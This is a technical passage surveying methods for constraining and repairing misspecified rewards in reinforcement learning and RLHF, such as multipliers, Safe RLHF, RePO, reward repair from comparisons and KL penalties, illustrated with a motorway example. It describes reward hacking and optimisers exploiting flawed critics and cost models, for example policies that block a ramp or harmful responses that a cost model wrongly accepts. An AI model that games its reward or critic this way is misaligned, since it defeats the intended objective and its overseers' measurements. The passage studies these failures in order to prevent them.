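Even when a suitable weight exists, engineers may need many training runs to find it. Ramirez and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits while using at most 50% of its connections. They began with two extreme penalty weights, which left 84.5% and 25.3% of the connections active, and then repeatedly tried a weight between the best two so far. The seventh run reached 50.5%, which was within their tolerance of one percentage point. They cite earlier work in which a multiplier reached the target in a single run. The drawback of searching for a weight was mainly the engineers' time, since accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96% in all seven runs.

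Their second test used a simple classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, first as penalty weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier. Fifteen step sizes hit the target and none of the weights did. The nearest weight, 2.15, overshot to 75% and gave an accuracy of 74%, compared with 84% for the multiplier. A finer search would probably have found a weight that worked, as the researchers acknowledge. The successful runs ended with multipliers of about 1.83, which falls between two weights on the list. A step size is therefore easier to choose than a weight, which has to be nearly exact.

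Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Deep Networks*, describe other studies, of image segmentation and human pose estimation, in which simple penalties outperformed Lagrangian methods. They attribute much of the trouble to instability when the network and the multipliers change together. Ramirez and colleagues accept that this instability can occur, particularly when training estimates the critic score from small batches of data, and that damping adds settings to tune. They also concede that a moderately tuned penalty is often good enough, and that a policy may meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data.

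They concede that a penalty may be more natural for "proxy quantities for which no clear threshold is available". This matters especially for a fixed proxy, because many critic scores have no clear threshold. Someone who has to fit a network on a phone knows what a 50% limit on active connections means, but a limit of 0.15 on a learned score is hard to interpret until someone has compared scores with actual outcomes.

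### Charging only for violations

The last column of the table uses an older technique, which charges for the excess over the limit and nothing else:

λ · max(0, C(π) − ε)

In the cosine problem, this penalty is zero up to x = arcsin 0.6, so the optimiser can lower cos x without penalty until it reaches that point. Continuing to π/2 would lower cos x by a further 0.8 but exceed the limit by 0.4. Any weight above 0.8/0.4 = 2 therefore makes the correct answer, x = arcsin 0.6, the optimum. Mathematicians call such a penalty "exact" because a large enough finite weight gives precisely the solution of the constrained problem. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exclude penalties on violations from their criticism, which concerns penalties that still apply after a policy has met the limit.

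Deep-learning engineers often square the excess to make the penalty smooth. The squared penalty is usually not exact, because it is almost zero for a tiny violation, so the optimiser settles slightly over the limit. Kervadec and colleagues point out another weakness when there are several limits. A limit that the network already meets adds nothing to the loss, so a training step that repairs one violation can cause another. Training can then go back and forth between the two.

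The same technique works on the four driving policies from the previous section: ordinary driving (proxy 10, critic score 0), smooth merging (12 and 0.1), crawling past the ramp (18 and 0.2) and blocking it (20 and 1). A limit of 0.15 on the critic score rules out crawling and blocking, and smooth merging then wins because its proxy is higher than ordinary driving's. No weight on an ordinary penalty makes smooth merging win. If the penalty applies only to the amount above the limit, any weight above 120 works, because crawling is 6 points ahead of smooth merging on the proxy and 0.05 over the limit.

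The choice of limit still matters. Any limit of at least 0.1 but less than 0.2 selects smooth merging. At 0.05 the cars drive ordinarily, and at 0.25 they crawl. Engineers who see only the proxy and the critic score cannot tell which of these limits is good.

### Limits on an average

Reinforcement learning usually limits the average critic score, because its algorithms work with expected totals. The optimiser can then crawl 75% of the time and drive ordinarily for the rest, which the limit on each policy ruled out. The average critic score is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, exactly at the limit, and the average proxy is 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 10 = 16. This beats smooth merging's proxy of 12, but the average intended value is −16.25, compared with 13 for smooth merging.

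The mixture also explains a well-known theorem, which Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. The theorem compares two quantities. The first is the best proxy that any policy can achieve within the limit. The second comes from replacing the limit with a multiplier and finding the largest value of:

J(π) − λ · (C(π) − ε)

For any λ, this value is at least as large as the best proxy value achievable under the limit, because a policy within the limit loses nothing from the second term and may gain from it. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on that best value. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest such bound and the best value itself.

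In the driving example, λ = 40 gives the lowest bound. At that weight, ordinary driving and crawling tie at 10, and adding back λε = 40 × 0.15 = 6 gives a bound of 16. If the optimiser must pick one of the four policies, it can reach at most 12 within the limit, which leaves a gap of 4. Mixing policies lets it reach 16, so the gap is zero.

Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero in ordinary constrained reinforcement learning if rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. Any mixture of two policies' occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy. The proxy and the critic score are both weighted sums over the occupancy measure, so they mix in the same proportions.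 The curve of the best achievable proxy against the limit therefore never dips below a straight line between any two of its points.

Smooth merging lies in such a dent. Its critic score is 0.1. An even split between crawling and ordinary driving has the same average critic score but a proxy of 14, two points higher than smooth merging's. This is also why no fixed weight selected smooth merging in the previous section. Allowing mixtures closes the duality gap by adding policies that beat smooth merging on the proxy. The theorem makes constrained problems easier to solve, but it does not guarantee that the solution is one people want.

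In practice, policies are neural networks, which cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues proved that the resulting loss is small if the network can approximate any policy closely, although the bound grows as future rewards count for more. They caution that common designs may not meet this condition, because the network often outputs only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. In their small demonstration, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. It learned to take the longer, safe route, but the gap grew when they made it treat each large block of the map as a single location.

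The result also depends on knowing how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the probabilities of moving between states are known only to lie within a range, and a policy must meet its limit in the worst case. The duality gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. Engineers who train in an imperfect simulator and want a limit to hold in reality are closer to this uncertain case.

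### Why the right multiplier may not give the right policy

When the gap is zero, the best multiplier gives the best achievable proxy value, but not necessarily the policy that achieves it. At λ = 40, crawling, ordinary driving and every mixture of the two have the same weighted reward, so maximising that reward doesn't single out the 75% mixture or rule out mixtures that break the limit.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example. An agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either site, and from a site it can stay or return to base. Choosing by coin flip at each step solves the problem exactly, with the agent spending a third of its time in each place.

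Suppose engineers give the agent 1 point for each step at the base and λ₁ or λ₂ points for each step at a site. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, the most it can, and has no reason to divide the rest evenly. If either weight is above 1, it stays forever at the site with the higher weight. If both equal 1, their optimal values as multipliers, all policies earn the same reward, so maximizing reward does not determine which one the agent should follow.

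For the same reason, training may never settle on an acceptable policy. The multiplier for a neglected site rises until the agent moves there, then falls while the multiplier for the other site rises. Each policy breaks a limit, even though their average over time meets every limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot in general stop training at some step and deploy the current policy.

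Their remedy is to keep updating the multipliers after deployment. During training, the policy receives the multipliers as an extra input and learns how to act for every setting of them. Once the policy is deployed, the multipliers track how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement, and the agent changes its behaviour accordingly. They proved that the long-run averages then meet every limit with probability one and that the objective comes close to its best possible value. The proof assumes that some policy meets every limit by some margin and that the measured rewards are accurate on average.

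This guarantee requires the critic to keep running for as long as the system is in use, and it covers only the long run. On the motorway, with λ starting at 0, the cars would block the ramp until λ passed 2.5 and then crawl while it rose to 40. Then λ would hover around 40, and the cars would crawl whenever it was below 40 and drive normally whenever it was above. People who reached the ramp during a crawling period would be stuck, however good the average was.

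### Limits on harm in language models

In language models, the critic is usually another trained model. Developers commonly fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated preferences about helpfulness from preferences about harmlessness. Their annotators ranked responses on each and labelled every response as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, which supplies the proxy. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which acts as the critic and scores responses with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

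They first required every response to any prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this for all possible responses, so they limited the average cost instead and enforced that limit with a multiplier. They also trained models with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than those from the multiplier.

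Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that human annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness also improved. The multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement. Between rounds, the researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data with new human labels, which kept the critic up to date with the responses it had to score.

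Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, object to limiting the average cost instead of the cost of every response. Suppose a model gives two responses with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the second response is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". Very cautious answers offset unsafe ones, through the same loophole that lets cars crawl for 75% of the time. To show that this happens in practice, they started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

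Their method, RePO, replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), so a very safe response counts as zero and cannot offset an unsafe one. The average of max(C, 0) is zero only if no response has a positive cost. This is the classical penalty on constraint violations, applied to each response separately. Slater's condition fails because no policy can bring this average below zero, so the usual duality theorem does not apply. RePO's penalty weight is therefore not a true multiplier, and it only rises, up to a cap.

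For two starting models, the table shows the share of responses judged safe, first by the cost model used in training and then by GPT-4.

| Model | Training | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 43.99% | 23.74% | 20 |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% | 39 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% | 24 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 41.59% | 21.98% | 20 |
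| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% | 31 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | 91.46% | 68.60% | 23 |

RePO did better by both measures, which supports limiting each response. But the difference in the last column, which was 20 points before any safety training, was larger in all four cases after training against the cost model, and much larger after Safe RLHF. We would expect this if the optimiser had found responses that the cost model wrongly accepted. It is hard to be sure, because GPT-4 judged a partly different set of prompts, so some difference was likely from the start.

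### What a met limit guarantees

Statistical tests can make a limit more reliable. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a model under a deliberately strict version of the average limit and then test it on prompts that they held back. The test calculates an upper bound on the average cost:

upper bound = mean + t · (standard deviation / √m)

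Here m is the number of test responses, and t depends on how much confidence the developers want. Suppose the limit is zero and 400 responses have a mean cost of −0.3 with a standard deviation of 2. At 95% confidence t is about 1.65, so the bound is −0.3 + 0.165 = −0.135 and the model passes. With a mean of −0.1, the bound would be 0.065. The procedure would then return "No Solution Found", and the developers could go back to the original model.

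If new prompts resemble the test prompts, this addresses one of the concessions above, that a limit met in training may fail on new data. The chance of releasing a model that breaks the limit is then at most 5%. But the guarantee applies only to costs as the learned cost model measures them. If that model gives low costs to some kind of harmful answer, more test prompts will make the cost estimate more precise without correcting that error.

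Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, worked out what an inaccurate critic does to a limit. Suppose the critic overstates the true rate of some behaviour by b on average. The multiplier stops moving when the critic's average equals the limit ε, and at that point:

true rate = ε − b

With a limit of 10%, a critic that reads 4 points too high holds the true rate at 6%, and one that reads 4 points too low allows 14%. Larger errors disable the mechanism. If the critic reads far too low, the policy seems to meet the limit from the start and the multiplier stays at zero. If it reads so high that no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier climbs until it reaches its cap.

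Han observed the last kind of failure while training a model that answers questions about images. The training set two limits of 10%, one on helping with harmful requests and one on refusing harmless ones. The critic estimated the refusal rate at 18% when the labelled rate was 2%, an error of 16 points. With that error, meeting the limit would have required a true refusal rate of −6%, which is impossible. The multiplier on refusals kept rising, so the model was pushed to refuse less, which made the limit on harm harder to meet.

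A critic can have this fault and still rank responses well. For instance, raising every score between 0 and 1 to the same power changes the average but not the order of the responses. Developers often test critics by how well they rank pairs of responses, and this test cannot detect the error that matters for a limit.

Han also found a fault in the training method, which samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. For a harmful prompt, the reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the critic's estimate of harm. The method then divides the differences in reward within each group by the group's standard deviation. The differences and the standard deviation are both proportional to 1 + λ, so the multiplier λ has no effect. In these runs λ rose above 3 without any benefit, and harmful answers were slightly more common (10.2%) than with no limit (8.9%). One solution is to standardise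 the reward and the cost separately before combining them, which *SafeDojo* (2026) also does for models that control robots.

Han corrected the critic's average using about 200 labelled responses for each question the critic answers. With separate standardisation, the original critic reduced harmful answers from 8.9% to 7.6%, and the corrected one reduced them to 4.8%. A larger language model supplied the labels and judged the final results, and a human check agreed with it fairly closely. When the critic's average was accurate, tightening the limit lowered harm as intended, but a 5% limit still gave 6.5% harmful answers on new prompts, which included types of attack absent from the training prompts.

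This correction is possible because people can label responses as harmful or harmless. Without such labels, b is unknown, and so is the true rate that a limit enforces. A constraint therefore only keeps the critic's score within the limit, even if that score is inaccurate. If the critic on the motorway scored crawling at 0.14 instead of 0.2, crawling would meet the limit of 0.15 on every trip, and the optimiser would always choose it.

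## Learning the missing part of the objective from human comparisons

People who cannot write a formula for good traffic can usually say which of two recordings of a motorway they prefer. Their choices can train the correction g, the difference between the intended reward and the proxy, without anyone having to name the proxy's fault or set a limit on it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their version of this idea Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR).

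### One round of repair

PBRR repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, which in the first round is the proxy p alone.
2. Record trajectories, usually complete runs, from this policy and from a reference policy, which may be crude.
3. Show people pairs of trajectories, one from each policy, and ask which they prefer.
4. Fit a neural network ĝ to all the comparisons so far, and use p + ĝ as the reward in the next round.

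The fourth step needs a model of how people choose. PBRR uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is standard in this field:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Here R is the total of p + ĝ along a trajectory. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts ĝ to maximize the probability of the choices people made.

The reference policy gives people different behavior to compare. If every recording shows a blocked ramp, their comparisons reveal little about whether blocking is bad.

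### Lowering reward instead of raising it

Comparisons alone don't determine ĝ. The four driving policies from earlier have proxy scores of 20 for blocking the ramp, 18 for crawling past it, 12 for smooth merging and 10 for ordinary driving, which is the reference policy. In the first round, the trained policy blocks the ramp, and people prefer ordinary driving. The correction can match their choice by raising the score of ordinary driving above 20 or by lowering the score of blocking below 10.

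If the correction raises the score of ordinary driving to 22, the next policy drives ordinarily. Comparing it with the reference adds no information, and the optimiser never tries smooth merging. If the correction instead lowers the score of blocking to 8, the next policy crawls. People again prefer ordinary driving, so the correction lowers crawling to 8 too. The third policy merges smoothly and people prefer it to the reference, which completes the repair.

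To favour lowering, PBRR trains ĝ on a loss with three parts:

loss = preference loss + a · (agreement term) + b · (disagreement term)

The preference loss is small when p + ĝ makes people's choices probable. The agreement term covers pairs that the original proxy ranks as people do. It averages ĝ(A)² + ĝ(B)², where ĝ(A) is the total correction along trajectory A, so it discourages any change to rewards that already give the right order. The disagreement term covers pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly and averages ĝ² for the preferred trajectory only. In the first round above, this term would add 144b to the loss if ĝ raised the reward for ordinary driving by 12, and nothing if ĝ lowered the reward for blocking by 12.

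This design suits proxies that give too much reward to bad behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this excess reward is the usual cause of reward hacking. The weights a and b shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so enough comparisons can override the bias towards lowering the reward.

The driving example is easier than real cases because the correction can change one policy's score without affecting the others. A real ĝ applies to individual steps, so a penalty learned from blocked ramps might also apply to cars that slow down to merge.

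PBRR can also stop too early. Suppose a fifth policy had an intended value of 16 but a proxy score of only 11. Once smooth merging beat the reference, the proxy's ranking would match people's judgements, so the loss would discourage further changes and the optimiser would never try the better policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example of this failure.

### Tests on four hackable proxies

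They tested PBRR on four tasks from the benchmark of Pan and colleagues, after rearranging the gridworld to make it harder.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Imitates real governments' strategies | 6,241 |
| Dosing insulin | Puts the cost of treatment before the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a simple controller | 1,521 |
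| Merging traffic | Rewards mean speed | Imitates a few runs of a model of human drivers | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | Rewards standing at a sprinkler, where dry tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

A program, rather than people, made every choice by applying the Bradley–Terry model to the true reward, because thousands of judgements from experts on insulin or epidemics would have cost too much.

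The baselines included methods that learn a whole reward from comparisons, a method that keeps the policy close to the reference without changing the reward, and the method from *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025). *Residual Reward Models* also learns a correction to the proxy, but it uses only the preference loss and chooses pairs from its own policy's trajectories.

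After two rounds, PBRR was well ahead of every baseline except in the traffic task, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. It later outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. Some baselines eventually caught up, but their true performance rose and fell from round to round. That is a serious drawback when nobody measures the intended objective, because the engineers cannot tell which rounds went well.

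These results averaged only three training runs per method. The researchers later added six more, and PBRR was significantly better than every baseline in at least one round of each task except traffic. No baseline was significantly better than PBRR after the first round of comparisons. One round is a lenient standard, but the direction of the results was consistent.

The other methods went wrong in different ways in the gridworld. The agent trained with the residual reward model went straight to the sprinkler. Its recordings differed mainly in how many tomatoes it passed on the way, so the comparisons raised the reward for those tomatoes and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. After 1,800 comparisons, a reward function learned from scratch rewarded the agent for being at a tomato, watered or not, so the agent stayed at one.

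Both the reference policy and the three-part loss contributed to PBRR's success. With the preference loss alone, PBRR became less stable and earned less true reward in every task. In the gridworld, the correction raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, which is the problem described above. The two baselines that also repair the proxy still needed more comparisons than PBRR in every task except traffic, even when given the full loss. Removing just one of the two extra terms did less damage, and hurt performance only in the pandemic task, where the agreement term mattered more, and in the insulin task, where the disagreement term did.

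Using a randomly initialised neural network as the reference policy worked about as well as using the original reference policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that a reference policy helps by visiting different situations rather than by performing well. The proxy did have to contain some information. When they replaced it with a random network in the gridworld, PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance. Performance also fell when they made the simulated labeller noisier, so that it was right 75% of the time on pairs it had previously judged correctly 90% of the time.

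### Training for longer on a repaired reward

A repaired reward may fail when a new policy trains on it, because the policy may find behaviour that the human comparisons didn't cover. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore trained new policies on their final rewards for longer than during repair. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task.

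Presumably the comparisons had corrected the reward only for behaviour the optimiser could find within a certain number of steps, and more steps took it beyond that behaviour. The researchers advise training any new policy for the same number of steps as during repair. This is sensible, but it means the repair is valid only for an optimiser of roughly that strength. The researchers detected the deterioration by measuring the true reward. Engineers who can't measure it would have to keep collecting comparisons to notice the deterioration.

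The tests also used the true reward for more than the simulated choices. The researchers picked network sizes and learning rates using trajectories from a policy trained on the true reward, both for PBRR and for the methods that learn a reward from scratch. A real project would have to pick these settings without such trajectories.

### Residual rewards for robots

Cao and colleagues' residual reward model worked much better in their experiments than in the gridworld. They trained simulated robots on tasks such as pressing buttons and opening doors. The proxy was typically a distance, for example from the robot's hand to the object. They rescaled the proxy to have a standard deviation of about 1 and limited the correction at each step to between −1 and 1. The correction could therefore offset only about one standard deviation of the proxy per step, which would not fully cancel a rare and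 very large undeserved reward.

In two tests, policies trained on the proxy alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the correction raised the success rate to 100%. The proxy also made learning less sensitive to bad labels. When 10% of the simulated choices were wrong, the model succeeded at button-pressing 98.8% of the time, compared with 16.0% for a method that learned the whole reward from comparisons. When 15% were wrong, the rates were 46.0% and 2.3%.

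Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that residual models do well on robots because distance proxies already lead a policy towards its goal. That can't be the whole explanation. Cao and colleagues also tried a negated proxy, which rewards moving away from the goal, and the robot still learned to press the button every time. The timing of the comparisons may matter too. Cao and colleagues collected 50 comparisons every 5,000 training steps, while the policy was still changing. In the other experiments, each policy had a full round of training before the next comparisons, and by then it may have done little except exploit the proxy.

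Cao and colleagues also ran a small test with five human volunteers, who made 400 comparisons between clips of a robot opening a window. The residual model learned faster than a method without a proxy. The screen showed each clip's cumulative reward as a rough guide. If this was the true reward, labellers would not have that help on a task whose goal nobody can measure.

Other kinds of human feedback besides comparisons can accompany a proxy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) ask the labeller to pick out a bad action in a short recording and supply a better one.

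### What the theorems about reward repair assume

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved two kinds of result about PBRR. The first is a bound on regret, the true return lost by not using the best policy. Over T rounds, the total regret of the policies that PBRR compares grows at most roughly in proportion to √T. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore only about doubles the bound, and the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

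The bound assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and that the true return is a weighted sum of known features of a trajectory. For the motorway, these features would have to include something like waiting time on the ramp. Someone who could list all the features would already know most of what the proxy leaves out and would only need to learn the weights.

The bound also requires an extra exploration rule. PBRR must track every policy that might still be best, and when its usual pair would be too uninformative, it compares the two policies in this set whose difference is most uncertain. Nobody can compute this set for large neural networks, so the researchers switched the rule off in the four main tasks, and the bound does not cover the version tested there.

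They tested the full version in three random environments, each with six states and 729 possible policies. Regret grew more slowly than √T, as predicted. To get this result, they had to use a much narrower margin of uncertainty than the theorem specifies, because the theorem's margin would not have ruled out any policy in a feasible number of rounds.

Their other result applies without the exploration rule. If the policy is the same in two successive rounds, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The proof has three steps:

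1. The policy is optimal under the repaired reward, so each of its trajectories has zero regret by that measure, and no reference trajectory can have less.
2. The repaired reward agrees with every human choice, and people always choose the trajectory with less true regret. The policy's trajectories therefore have no more true regret than any of the reference's.
3. Averaging over trajectories gives the policy at least as high a true return.

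Engineers can check whether the policy has stopped changing and whether the repaired reward fits every comparison. The proof also requires that people have compared every trajectory one policy can produce with every trajectory the other can produce, which is impossible in most large environments.

It is even harder to check the assumption that people judge by regret, meaning how far each action fell short of the best one available, and never make a mistake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that regret predicts people's judgements of short clips better than total reward does, but acknowledge it is unclear whether people would judge whole trajectories this way. Their simulated labellers used total reward and made random errors, so the experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions either.

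The guarantee is also only as strong as the reference policy. A random network may be good enough as the reference policy in the experiments, but then the theorem guarantees only that the result is no worse than random behaviour.

### Treating the proxy as evidence

Inverse reward design tries to infer the intended objective from the proxy itself, without further human judgements. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose a proxy because it leads to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. For each candidate true reward w, the probability that the designer would write proxy p is then:

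P(p | w) ∝ exp(β · expected true return under w when a robot optimises p in the design environment)

β measures how well the designer chooses proxies. Bayes' rule converts these probabilities into the probability of each candidate w, given the proxy that the designer wrote.

Suppose a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly over dirt and grass, and the robot later meets lava. The design environment had no lava, so a penalty for lava would have made no difference there. If entering a lava cell could be worth −10, 0 or +5, the proxy gives no reason to prefer any of these values. Suppose the direct route crosses one lava cell and a detour lowers the reward by 3. The average value of the lava cell is about −1.7, so a robot that plans by averages drives through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward, −10, so it takes the detour.

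In gridworld tests, a robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. The method worked even when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each cell. Both robots did worse when the proxy depended on a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. Inverse reward design did worse because it could only use a weighted sum of the 50 numbers as the reward, and the behaviour it had to explain was planned on the classifier's output, which is not such a sum.

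Worst-case planning, like side-effect penalties, needs a point of comparison, because adding a constant to a feature can change which plan is best in the worst case, even though it doesn't change which plan is best on average. The researchers found that comparing each plan with typical behaviour in the design environment worked best in their tests, but they expected the right comparison to vary between situations.

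They also acknowledge that the robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good. It would drive around an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it drives around lava. The method assumes that the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the features the robot observes.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that inverse reward design requires a proxy that leads to near-optimal behaviour in the environment for which it was chosen, and that none of their four tasks meets this condition. The motorway task fails because optimising mean speed leads to a blocked ramp, which the inference would treat as evidence of what the designers wanted. The approach is better suited to proxies that work well at first and are later used in new conditions.

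### Weighting a heuristic against a trusted reward

Sometimes engineers do have a trustworthy reward, but it arrives too rarely to train on efficiently. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, combine such a "primary" reward with a frequent but possibly misleading "auxiliary" one:

training reward = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) · primary + φ₃(s) · auxiliary

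Here s is the state and a is the action. An inner loop trains a policy on this mixture. An outer loop measures how much primary reward the policy collects and adjusts φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ to increase that reward. If the auxiliary reward is harmful, the outer loop can reduce φ₃ to zero or make it negative.

In one experiment, a gridworld agent received 100 points for reaching a goal and an auxiliary reward of 50 for entering the central square, so it could gain by returning there repeatedly. The outer loop learned to penalise the central square instead. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps, the auxiliary reward favoured the actions of a very poor policy. Adding the two rewards gave a score of 9, while learning the weights gave 476. Learning the weights protected against this bad auxiliary reward, but with a helpful one it scored slightly lower than simple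 addition (487 against 499).

They also tried the shaping formula of Ng and colleagues. It scored 9 with the helpful auxiliary reward and 500 with the harmful one, roughly the reverse of the desired result. The auxiliary rewards depended on actions as well as states, so the theorem guaranteeing that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged did not apply.

The fixed proxy, mean speed, has to be the auxiliary reward, and the primary reward has to come from a trusted signal, such as an occasional survey of complete journey times. If mean speed is the primary reward, the outer loop will adjust the weights to block the ramp more effectively. Gupta and colleagues also assume that the inner loop settles on a fixed policy, because they calculate how that policy would change with each weight.

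### When the model cannot express the reward

Learning from comparisons can fail even when the comparisons are perfect and unlimited. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, demonstrate this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the model itself as a reward function:

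implicit reward of a response = β · log(its probability now / its probability under the reference model)

The number β sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference. DPO adjusts the model until these implicit rewards predict people's choices. This would give the same result as learning a reward and then optimising it if the model could represent every possible set of probabilities, but real models have too few parameters for that.

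In a simple example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single parameter θ gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Raising the first probability therefore always lowers the second. The reference model has θ = 0, so all three responses are equally likely. If most of the comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO raises θ because the first is better. At θ = 0.2, the probabilities are 40%, 27% and 33%. The best response is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.94. If most of the comparisons were between the first response and the second, DPO would lower θ and the average reward would rise.

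The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an auxiliary variable δ to the implicit reward of each response in the data when computing the loss. A penalty restricts δ to patterns that would not change the best policy near the reference model. In the example, δ must be equal for the first two responses and can take any value for the third. The implicit rewards are (α, −α, 0), where α = βθ. Adding δ to them fits all three true rewards exactly when α = −0.5 and δ = (2.5, 2.5, 1). Since α is negative, θ is too, so the model now favours the best response regardless of which pair people compared most often.

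Gopalan and colleagues proved that AuxDPO comes close to the best policy the model can represent, given a large enough β and unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. A large β keeps the model close to its reference, so the theorem does not cover large changes in behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO.

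AuxDPO corrects a mismatch between the model and the reward behind people's choices. If the labellers overlook some harm, that reward will omit it too, and δ cannot correct the omission. The three-response example also suggests a risk for reward repair, because a correction ĝ that is too simple to fit every comparison will mostly fit the common ones. In PBRR, the engineers' choice of reference policy partly determines which comparisons are common.

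## The KL penalty toward a reference policy

A learned correction has to identify what the proxy gets wrong. The most common add-on in language-model training skips that step and charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy in any direction. The assumption is that the proxy is most reliable for the kind of output the reference already produces. The optimiser solves:

maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

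Here y is a response from the policy π, r(y) is its proxy reward, E is the average over responses, and β is the usual name in this literature for the penalty weight λ. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's responses, measured in nats. If the policy gives a response ten times as often as the reference does, each occurrence counts as log 10, or about 2.3 nats, in the average.

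In RLHF, the reference is often the language model from just before reinforcement learning began. The reward usually comes once, at the end of a response. But training code typically spreads the penalty over the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

### The best policy under the penalty

This objective has an exact solution. For a single response, the reward minus the penalty is:

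r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = −β log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)) )

The products π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this and averaging over responses gives:

objective = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the unique best policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives this result on the condition that Z is finite.

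The formula multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If one response scores β points more than another, the formula multiplies its odds against the other by e, about 2.7. For a 10-point difference, the factor is 148 at β = 2 and about 22,000 at β = 1.

The table applies the formula to the four driving policies from earlier sections. Suppose the reference policy drives normally on 90% of trips, merges smoothly on nearly 10%, crawls past the ramp on one trip in 10,000, and blocks it on one in 100,000.

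| β | Ordinary | Smooth merging | Crawling | Blocking | Average proxy | Average intended value | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 10.2 | 10.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 76% | 23% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 42% | 34% | 14% | 10% | 12.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 15% | 84% | 19.7 | −29.2 | 10.7 |

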